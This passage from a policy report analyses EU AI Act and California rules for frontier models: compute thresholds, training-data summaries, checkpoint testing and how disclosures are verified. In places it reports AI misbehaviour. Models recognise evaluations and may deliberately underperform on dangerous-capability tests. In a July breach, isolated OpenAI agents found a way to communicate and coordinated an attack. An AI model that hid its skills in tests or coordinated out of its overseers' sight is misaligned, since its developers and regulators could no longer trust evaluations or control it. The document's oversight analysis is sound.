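Excluding the teacher model's compute from the count spares developers that train on the output of other companies' models from having to estimate that compute, which they often do not know. But the exclusion also applies to developers that trained the teacher themselves and know how much compute it used.

### Modifying another company's model

In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission made the threshold relative because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model, so under a fixed threshold a small change to a very large model would count the same as a complete overhaul of a small one.

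The company modifying the model often will not know how much compute was used to train the original. If it cannot estimate the figure either, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models, which the Commission generally identifies by a threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

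The substitute can be much stricter than the normal rule. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and another company adds 5 × 10^24. If the original figure is public, the addition is less than 2% of it and the company takes on no duties as a provider. If the original developer keeps the figure secret and the company cannot estimate it, the same addition makes the company the provider of a systemic-risk model, and it must notify the Commission.

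Under this rule, a model can also cross the threshold without triggering a notice. If a company takes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, but the addition is just under a third of the original compute. By the Commission's test, the company is not a provider and owes no notice, although the original developer would have owed one for the same work. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant. Few modifications currently meet the test, and the Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

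SB 53 has no one-third rule. Its threshold applies to the compute the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that fine-tunes another's model would normally need to use more than 10^26 operations of its own to be covered.

### Where compute misleads

Like the California report, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers compute most useful as a first filter. Better data, optimisation techniques and new architectures let developers get the same capabilities from less compute, so a model below the threshold can do what once took a model far above it. That is a reason to lower the threshold. But the training compute of notable models also grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a fixed threshold catches more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, which is a reason to raise it.

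Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs, although using more of it often produces better results. Erben and colleagues exclude this compute from thresholds for developers because it is used downstream. Their reasoning makes sense when a customer pays for the extra compute, but it is less convincing when a developer runs an unreleased model extensively on its own research, because the developer then controls both the training and the use.

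Small models may have dangerous skills too. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data. Its score on a test of mathematical reasoning rose from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of its original training compute. Similar training might strengthen a hazardous skill with similarly little compute. Specialised models can also fall outside the EU threshold. The research group Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP and found no publicly disclosed biology models. A biology model that can do only a narrow set of tasks would not count as general-purpose, however much compute it took to train.

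The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but without a notice, officials will usually learn about the model only after its release. Designation can therefore cover models that the threshold misses, but it will seldom provide early warning.

### How many models pass each threshold

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and 22 more that might have. The newest on its list date from mid-2025, so the number is now certainly higher. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. It forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the lower threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed the higher one.

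Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. It includes only publicly known models and counts each new training run once, however many versions the developer makes from it.

Many of these figures are educated guesses. When a developer discloses neither the hardware it used nor its model's size, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models whose compute it knew, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An outsider relying on that estimate would have wrongly concluded that the model exceeded the EU threshold.

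The growing numbers have led to calls for a higher EU threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pressed for one to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 tens more models were about to pass the threshold and the Commission had not committed to changing it. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the figure as "currently under review". It is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, without a full new law.

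Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 because they think it should cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Even that threshold would cover about 30 models by the start of 2027 under Epoch AI's central projection, though some of them will be old. A 10^26 threshold would also exempt the developer in the worked example from giving notice.

The number of models above a compute threshold matters more for some duties than for others. An official can read a hundred notices of a few lines each but could not closely examine a hundred models. The AI Act uses the same threshold to require the notice and to presume that a model needs risk assessments, incident reports and stronger security. With separate thresholds, the Commission could raise the one for the heavier duties and still hear early about a wide range of models.

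### Alternatives to compute

The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told the legal news service Out-Law that the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks and capability indicators. He noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute.

A trigger based on test results cannot work before training because there is no model to test yet. Even after training, results depend on how testers phrase their questions, and a developer can stay below a threshold by training its model to do badly. Benchmarks also go out of date once most models score near the maximum. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asks for a capability-based option but accepts compute for now. It cites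 the rapid turnover of benchmarks and the lack of standard methods as reasons not to rely fully on benchmarks.

A spending threshold would work before training, since developers budget for their runs. Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million. But the price of compute falls every year, so legislators would have to keep adjusting the threshold. They would also have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments, a decision they mostly avoid by counting FLOP.

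Another proposal is a moving threshold, set for example at a tenth of the largest known training run. It would rise as the largest runs grow, without new legislation. But a developer's duties would then depend on its competitors. A run planned above the threshold could fall below it a month later because a rival had announced a much larger one. Leading companies could also time their announcements to move the threshold.

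Erben and colleagues would keep compute as the first trigger and ask for more information as it becomes available. The developer would notify the regulator when it had allocated the compute, send a fuller report when training ended, and report again once the model was final. In the worked example, the first notice would give the forecast of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The second report, sent soon after day 64, could give the measured total and the first test results from the trained model, so officials would have evidence of its capabilities before deciding whether the heavier duties should apply.

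## Records and tests during training

A report sent when training ends can contain only what somebody recorded along the way. A developer can usually work out its training compute afterwards from cluster logs and invoices, but the origins of data and the results of tests are harder to reconstruct. A year after a run, staff may be unable to say where a batch of text came from or what the model could do in the third week. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar reason for keeping records before anything goes wrong, because information about the causes of a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company becomes aware of it.

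### What a provenance record holds

A provenance record describes where a dataset came from and what the developer did to it before training. It lists the source, the date of collection, the licence or other legal basis for using the data, the filters engineers applied, and the dataset's share of the training mix.

Suppose a developer's crawler, a program that copies web pages, collects text from a group of gardening forums in March 2026. The record would name the crawler and the forums' domains, state whether the sites had opted out of such copying at the time, and identify the version of each filter used on the text. It also needs to include both the amount of data and the number of times the run used it, because repetition changes the forums' share of the training mix. If filtering cuts the text from 40 billion tokens to 22 billion, and the model sees each of them once in a run of 15 trillion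 tokens, the forums make up about 0.15% of the mix. If the model sees each of them three times in a run of the same length, the share rises to 0.44%.

Staff can't easily work out later where training data came from or what terms applied to it. Websites change their terms and delete pages. When the same article appears on 50 sites, deduplication keeps one copy and may discard the addresses of the other 49. The finished weights contain no list of sources.

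The EU's rules allow gaps in the training data summaries of older models. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a provider that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary of its training data. If information is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, the provider can leave it out and explain why. The Commission mentions no such allowance for newer models.

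The record is also useful for safety work. Samwald and colleagues list reviewing training data, for example for signs of poisoning or tampering, as one way to investigate a model's risks. If staff discover that someone planted malicious text in a dataset, they can use a dated record to identify the checkpoints saved before the model trained on it.

### Three disclosures that depend on it

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, and the Code of Practice includes a Model Documentation Form for it. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that the form specifies who may receive each item: the AI Office, national authorities or the companies that build on the model. The form's data section, as reproduced by the compliance-software company Dastra, covers the types and provenance of the data and how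 the developer obtained and selected them. Providers that use the form complete it by the time they place the model on the market, and the AI Office sees it only on request.

The second disclosure is a public summary of the training content, which providers must write on a template that the Commission published in July 2025. The summary covers public, private, scraped, user and synthetic data, and the steps the provider took to respect copyright and remove illegal content. For scraped data, the provider must name its crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of the domains it scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The summary is due by the day the model reaches the EU market. If the provider later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

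California's equivalent, the Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), took effect on 1 January 2026. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes it as requiring a "high-level summary" in twelve categories, including the types of data, copyrighted and private material, how the developer acquired and cleaned the data, and any synthetic data. The Act applies to developers of generative AI in general, not only frontier developers. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) notes that the Act also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model.

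All three duties fall due when the developer makes the model available, and a developer that never releases a model in the relevant market can avoid both summaries. But developers have to start collecting the evidence before release. For example, to list the top 10% of domains, engineers have to count the text from each domain while they still have the page addresses. If the first cleaning step removes the addresses and nobody keeps the original crawl, the company can only guess which domains belong on the list.

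### What developers have published

Since the EU duty began in August 2025, independent researchers have done much of the public checking. In a study supported by Mozilla, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) divided the Commission's template into 242 checks. An evaluator scored each check 1, 0.5 or 0, weighted by importance, and a second researcher verified the scores. The scores gave one grade for transparency, based on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and one for usefulness, based on how easily readers can find and understand it.

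In January 2026 the researchers found only five documents to assess.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

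Only Phi-4 failed. In its document, Microsoft omitted the section on user data and answered a question about scraping by saying that it follows the law on personal information. The grade is fair criticism of the document, but it is not evidence that Microsoft broke the law. Microsoft had not labelled the file as the summary that the AI Act requires, and because Phi-4 came out in December 2024, its summary is not due until August 2027 under the Commission's timetable.

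The high grades also need to be interpreted cautiously, because the evaluators worked from the published documents and could not compare them with the training data. Bria said that it had trained only on licensed data, which left it with little to disclose.

The search found no summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Some of these companies had published a few lines instead, which Open Future, a European digital-policy group, reproduced in full in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). OpenAI's passage for GPT-5 was a single sentence mentioning public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and trainers. In a March 2026 article on their findings, Blankvoort and colleagues suggested that large developers were exploiting the year between the start of the duty and its enforcement. They argued that if small open-source teams could complete the template,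 well-funded companies could too.

That argument holds for effort but less well for legal risk. A company with a large crawl has more to list than a small team that used public datasets, and each entry may lead to a copyright claim. Open Future offers another possible explanation, that full summaries would reveal how similar the companies' data is. If every large developer has scraped nearly all the public web, their domain lists would be similar and reveal few trade secrets.

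Developers published many more summaries around the time enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of the study's three researchers work, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, including some from all six companies that had published none in January, and 46 models whose summaries appeared to be missing. Both counts had more than doubled since August, and developers had released more models in the meantime.

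The large developers' grades are mediocre. For transparency, OpenAI's and Google's assessed summaries got C+, and Anthropic's got C or C+. For usefulness, OpenAI's and Anthropic's got D+, and Google's got C. Pleias, a much smaller French developer, got A+ on both measures for one of its summaries. These grades somewhat overstate the legal problem, because the researchers' method counts the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward fuller answers.

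The omissions are better evidence of non-compliance. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Many providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated versions, so readers could not look up the pages. Other statements were too vague for a copyright holder to tell what the company did. Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a particular method to filter illegal content.

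GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved in the July breach, was still listed in December as missing a summary, although GPT-5.6 Luna had one. This may be lawful, because the Commission lets several models share a summary if its contents would be identical for each, and a model built on another need only add the data used for the modification. But a summary must identify the models it covers, so readers should be able to tell whether Luna's also covers Sol.

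The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the Commission had approached developers that had not published the template or had ignored informal questions, Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A company that does not answer a formal request can receive a second one, and then a fine. A company that fails to publish a summary can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

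The early Californian disclosures were just as general. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic kept close to the law's phrase "high-level summary". The statute gives developers more discretion than the EU template does because it doesn't require a list of domains. Enforcement is also less certain. Sharron and colleagues discuss the state's Unfair Competition Law as a possible route. xAI has challenged AB 2013 in federal court, arguing that it forces disclosure of trade secrets and compels speech. The court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

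### The decisions behind a dataset

Orr argues that even a detailed summary would omit the most important information, the developer's reasons for building the dataset as it did. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all run their own crawlers, but outsiders do not know how those crawlers find new pages or decide which to copy first. Research on crawlers shows that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions. A list of domains would show which sites were copied but not how they were chosen. Orr also objects that developers build datasets by trial and error but document them afterwards as a tidy sequence of steps, so readers cannot see where the developer could have chosen differently.

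*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* compares the rules to nutrition labels and criticises legislators for making too little use of research into which disclosures work.

Orr's objection matters more to some readers than to others. A newspaper checking whether a company copied its articles needs the domain list and the crawler's name, and has little use for the reasons. Someone investigating bias or worried about hazardous knowledge does need the reasons. The public template covers the removal of illegal content, but most published virology is legal, so a developer can complete the template without mentioning whether it filtered virology out.

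The EU's confidential form partly meets the objection. It asks how the developer selected its data, and how and why it made key design choices in training. The recommended length for the answer on design choices is 200 words, which is short for a project that took hundreds of people a year. A dated log of decisions, kept as engineers made them, would address Orr's complaint about tidied-up histories better than a longer form. Companies have a reason not to keep one, because copyright holders who sue could demand to see it. Orr recognises that such lawsuits have encouraged secrecy.

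### Testing a model while it trains

Staff can test a saved checkpoint months later, but by then the result cannot affect the decision to continue training. The Code of Practice therefore requires signatories to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. Each company chooses the trigger points for these tests and must describe and justify them in its safety framework. They can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, the compute used to run the model, or the tools it can operate. A worrying result should lead to broader or deeper testing. The company must complete a full risk assessment before the model reaches the market, but need not repeat earlier work that is still valid.

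The developer in the previous section plans a run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP over 64 days. Suppose its framework requires much stronger safeguards once a model scores 60% on questions about fixing failed virology experiments. The scores that follow are invented.

Before the run, the developer trains three small models with a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the planned compute. They score 17%, 27% and 37% on a set of 200 questions, a gain of ten points for each tenfold increase. If the trend continues, the full model will score 47%. Scores on many tasks do not follow such a steady trend, so staff also record a range, perhaps 40% to 55%, and their assumptions. The Code also allows a company to give a range of dates or a probability distribution when it forecasts when its models will reach the next risk tier, as long as it justifies the forecast.

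Next, staff schedule the tests. If they test each time compute has grown fourfold, they will test on days 4, 16 and 64. That leaves 48 days without a test, during which the model receives three-quarters of its training. If they also test at least every two weeks, they will add tests on days 30, 44 and 58. Choosing the dates in advance makes it harder for a manager to postpone a test that might delay the project.

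On day 16, staff copy the checkpoint, give the copy enough post-training to answer questions, and run the 200-question test. The trend line predicts 41% for this amount of compute, and the model scores 44%.

That looks well below 60%, but a score from 200 questions has a margin of error of about seven points, so the model's true score could be as high as 51%. The model could also improve a great deal before the next test. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a set of suggestions published before the first AI safety summit, recommends a lower buffer threshold, so that a developer acts before its model reaches the dangerous level. It also recommends defining thresholds precisely enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one.

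Suppose the company has set a buffer at 50% and requires a fuller test whenever the margin of error extends past it. Specialists then spend several days testing the checkpoint with 1,000 questions, better prompts and search tools. The score rises to 52%, with a margin of about three points. If the model gains another six points by the end of the run, as the trend suggests, it will reach 58% before full post-training, which could easily take it past 60%.

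After the test, managers have to decide whether to pause training, continue, or continue only after strengthening security. The record of their decision should include the evidence they had, who decided, any staff objections, and the result that would make them stop. It should also explain why they ended the test when they did, since another week of work might have raised the score.

Outsiders seldom see such judgements. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, complains that when providers choose what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, they do not have to disclose these choices as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. The Code requires a model report to explain how the company decided to proceed, but the company writes that report for release,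 possibly months after the decision on day 16. Without a record from the time, the company may describe the choice as easier than it was.

### How often companies test

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and these policies commonly include tests of whether models are approaching dangerous thresholds. Earlier versions of two policies set numerical intervals for testing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three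 months of fine-tuning progress.

Both companies have since revised their policies, so these figures may no longer apply. They still show why it is hard to choose a testing interval. Within a single 64-day run, a sixfold rule would leave 53 days between the last two tests. A model could also change a lot in three months of fine-tuning, and more in six.

Testing more often takes more staff time and may interrupt the run, so it makes sense to combine frequent automated tests with occasional thorough ones. For example, METR's (2025) sample framework for companies that follow the Code sets separate trigger points for lighter and full evaluations. It also includes safety margins, as well as open-ended testing to find unanticipated behaviour.

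California does not set a testing interval either, but it requires large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that promises to test every two weeks therefore breaks the law if it skips a test, though a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only to test "regularly".

### Why a low score may mislead

An unfinished checkpoint may understate the final model's capabilities for reasons besides its shorter training. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of a run, and the model's error falls noticeably as they do. A checkpoint taken a quarter of the way through therefore tends to perform worse than a finished model trained with the same amount of compute. It also has not had full post-training. Staff can reduce both problems by putting a copy of the checkpoint through a shortened version of the final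 stages, as the developer in the example partly did. They cannot eliminate these problems, because they may not yet have designed the post-training that will improve the model most.

Testers may also fail to draw out a skill the model already has. A model that fails with a plain question may succeed with a better prompt, a search tool or more attempts. An attacker who can recognise a correct answer needs only one success, so if the model solves a problem 20% of the time and each attempt is independent, the attacker has a 67% chance of getting the answer within five tries.

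Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises, requires testers to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities and to match the resources of people who might misuse it. Those methods can include fine-tuning the model, giving it tools and allowing it more computation per question. But the Code exempts the lighter tests from Appendix 3. This keeps frequent testing affordable, but it makes a low score at a checkpoint weak evidence that the model is safe. A high score is much more informative, provided the model has not seen the answers. Staff can also use the provenance record to check whether the test questions were in the training data.

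The hardest problem to correct is that a model may recognise a test and behave well because of it, or deliberately do badly on a dangerous task. In its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. Such signs make good behaviour in a test less reassuring, although they do not prove that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.

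A model's recognition that it is being tested probably distorts tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. The model can easily refrain from deception during a test, but hiding a skill requires it to fail convincingly and consistently, and fine-tuning may bring the skill out anyway. Developers can make tests more like ordinary work and compare the results with the model's behaviour in actual use. They can also record, at every checkpoint, how often the model's output mentions that it may be in a test. If the rate jumps between two checkpoints, staff can look for the cause in the training between them.

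### Matching duties to records

The table covers the duties from earlier sections as well as the data disclosures.

| Duty | Record or test that supports it | When staff need to make it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 52 notice | Compute forecast and running total | Before the run, then throughout it |
| EU Code: safety framework | Test points with reasons; forecast of the next risk tier with assumptions | Before confirming the framework |
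| EU Code: lighter tests | Checkpoint results, with the test version and the methods used to draw out skills | At each test point |
| EU Code: model report | Full risk assessment; log of decisions to continue | During training and before release |
| EU: technical documentation | Provenance record; notes on design choices | While collecting, filtering and mixing data |
| EU: public training-data summary | Provenance record, with crawler names, collection dates and text per domain | While crawling, before discarding page addresses |
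| California: AB 2013 summary | Provenance record, with copyright status, personal information and synthetic data | While collecting and processing data |
| California, New York and Illinois: safety framework | Written thresholds and test methods; dated evidence that staff followed them | Before publication, then continuously |
| California: transparency report | Results of the risk assessments that the framework promises | Before release |
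| California and New York: summary of internal-use risks | Risk assessment of the models staff use, supported by checkpoint tests | Before and during internal use |
| EU and states: incident reports | Test transcripts, monitoring logs and the checkpoint involved | Continuously, before any incident |

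## Who receives the information and how it can be checked

A developer can keep all these records and show almost none of them to anyone. What it must disclose, and to whom, largely determines who could later find out that a report was wrong.

### Three audiences

Anything a developer publishes reaches journalists, academics and customers, but also rivals and attackers. These readers can compare a company's document with its earlier ones or a competitor's without permission, but they cannot require the company to disclose more.

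A government body can question a developer, keep the answers confidential and penalise the company for false ones. Developers send confidential reports to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the AI Office in the EU. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will oversee the law, while the attorney general can sue for penalties. These bodies may not have the staff to interpret what they receive.

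Selected outside experts, such as METR, can work with the model itself, but they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them. When METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set the dates they could examine.

A company can disclose the same fact to each audience in a different form. It might announce that its security meets its own standard, give officials the security plan, and pay a specialist to try to break in.

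### What to share before training, and with whom

Belfield lists eight kinds of information that companies could share before a frontier training run. He makes fairly clear recommendations for some, such as security. For dates, compute, data and expected capability, he describes what rivals might learn and what the public would gain, but leaves others to weigh the two. A workable rule for those four is to give officials the full details and publish only what a rival could not use.

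| Information | Who should receive it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Government and the chosen testers; the public after release | Testers and cyber agencies have to schedule staff, but a rival could bring forward its own launch |
| Expected compute | Government gets the figure; the public learns whether it passes a legal threshold | Officials need the number to apply the threshold, but it also reveals what the run costs |
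| Pretraining data | Government and specialists learn of hazardous content and precautions against poisoning; the public gets a general description | Biological sequence data may point to dangerous skills, but companies pay for data their rivals lack |
| Expected capability | Government and testers get the full forecast; the public learns whether the company expects to reach a risk threshold | Agencies can prepare, but a detailed forecast tells rivals what to match |
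| Plans for monitoring the model during training | The public gets an outline; government and experts get the details | An outline reassures people, but details may expose weak points |
| Cluster location, owner, energy source and size | Government gets everything; the public gets all but the site of a particular run | Officials want to know that nobody is carrying out a large run in secret, but naming the site could attract attacks |
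| Security measures | The public learns whether they meet the company's commitments; government gets the details | Attackers could use the details |
| Testers, their resources and their time | The public | Companies name their testers after training anyway, and readers can check whether the testing happened as planned |

Belfield is less worried about revealing the location than the table suggests. He argues that a one-gigawatt cluster makes economic sense only for training, so it will be increasingly easy to tell where a frontier run is happening, and that satellite images already show gas turbines and power connections. This argument is weaker now that developers also use a lot of computing capacity to run models for customers and for their own research. A very large site may not be training anything, so naming the site of a training run would give an attacker new information.

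Officials can start with a narrow question about the training data, such as whether it includes biological sequences. The answer reveals little about the company's licensing deals, but it doesn't help copyright holders, who have to wait for the public summary at release.

Belfield argues for publishing the testing plan because it could encourage companies to compete on testing. If one company promises an uplift study, which resembles a clinical trial and measures how much the model helps people with a dangerous task, others may feel they have to match it. Such studies cost more and take longer than automated tests, so a company that leaves them until the end may run out of time.

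He also says that telling the public or a government about a training run should not raise antitrust concerns, but a private exchange among a few rivals might. Companies that want to compare security methods could therefore do so through a government or another third party.

For a particular training run, the laws now in force provide little of this beyond the compute figure in the EU's Article 52 notice.

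### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reason to withhold trade secrets and security information, but not test results that are merely embarrassing. A trade secret, such as a data mixture that produces a better model for the same money, is valuable because rivals don't have it. It often loses that value within a year or two, so delaying publication may be enough to protect it. Security information would help someone steal the model's weights or get past a safeguard, and a security weakness stays dangerous until someone fixes it.

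SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish, but only when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation). The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original information for five years.

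For example, a developer might remove two paragraphs on how it detects theft of its weights and state that publishing them would help thieves. Readers would then know what was missing and could judge the reason. Because the developer has a duty to keep the original, it should still have the full text if the attorney general sues in 2030 over a framework from 2027.

No official has to approve a redaction, and the statute gives the state no routine right to see the redacted text. The attorney general would probably have to obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit. A developer that redacts too much therefore runs little risk unless someone already suspects it of doing so.

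California restricts access to documents that go only to the state. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to reports on internal use to staff with "a specific need to know", and these reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must also report each year, in anonymised and aggregated form, on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. With so few frontier developers, it may be hard to make this annual report both informative and anonymous. If the office reviewed only one incident in a year, almost any detail could identify the company.

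Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and other confidential information it receives. The AI Office can therefore ask for more than a company would publish, but the public has to rely on the Office's judgement of that information.

### Sharing reports between states

Confidentiality also limits what governments share with each other. SB 53 allows California's officials to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". They must first seriously consider trade secrets and security. The provision does not mention regulators in other states or cover the periodic summaries of risks from internal use.

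From January, New York's shorter reporting deadline could mean that it knows about a critical safety incident twelve days before California does.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already have. New York is an obvious place to start because the office that will oversee its AI law sits within a financial regulator. Narayan is mainly concerned about models that the public never sees, which companies sometimes run with fewer safeguards. In the July breach, OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate and coordinated the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

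An existing system should be quicker to adopt than a new one, and states would not have to wait for Congress. However, a thief who broke into a shared platform might obtain several companies' reports at once, and the platform would distribute false reports as efficiently as true ones.

### From disclosure to verification

Verifying a developer's disclosure means testing it against other evidence, such as a second document, a supplier's invoice, a witness or a repeated calculation. A company that reports a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP has disclosed its compute, but the figure remains unverified until someone compares it with evidence that the company could not easily have made up.

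Bommasani and colleagues described their approach as "trust but verify", and SB 53 largely follows their advice. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

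California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company or model is covered. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

### Checking whether the numbers agree

Belfield suggests checking whether the reported figures are roughly in proportion. This is the least demanding check, since it needs only the developer's own report.

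Suppose a developer reports a 64-day run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP on a cluster of 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the compute by the length of the run gives an average speed of 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP per second. The cluster's peak speed is 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so the report implies that the run used less than 7% of the peak, when 20% to 60% is normal.

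If the whole cluster had worked on this model at even 20% of its peak, the run would have used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold. There may be an innocent explanation, such as other teams using most of the chips, but an official who does this arithmetic has a reason to ask the developer about it.

Predicted capability is harder to use this way because compute is a poor guide to performance on particular tasks, so a forecast that looks too low may be an honest mistake. A company that intends to deceive can also make its false figures agree, so this check mainly catches mistakes and careless lies.

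### The complaint about Astra

Outsiders can also compare a company's promises with what it later publishes. In September 2026 the Midas Project did this with OpenAI's releases and concluded that it had broken SB 53 at least three times that year, Forlini reported.

In May, OpenAI published the safety framework that the law requires, called the Frontier Governance Framework. It committed the company to assess every new model for four risks and give it a tier from one to three for each. The risks are cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

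OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated the models under a separate document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. The company said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and that the document from May explains how its practices match regulatory requirements.

That reply is partly persuasive for cyber risk, because the public did learn of an alarming rating, though on a different scale. It is much weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise, at release, the assessments they carried out under their frameworks. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control, it should have published a summary. If it made no such assessment, it seems to have departed from its own framework. Readers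 can't tell from the published documents whether it made the assessment.

An earlier dispute concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog, had complained about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered that the framework's extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with an ability to work independently for long periods. It considered the watchdog's reading wrong but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

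Both complaints cost little to make, and both were possible only because California requires companies to publish their frameworks. The complaints also give companies a reason to promise less. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer that has read about the Astra complaint may leave numbered tiers out of its next framework.

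### Penalties for false statements

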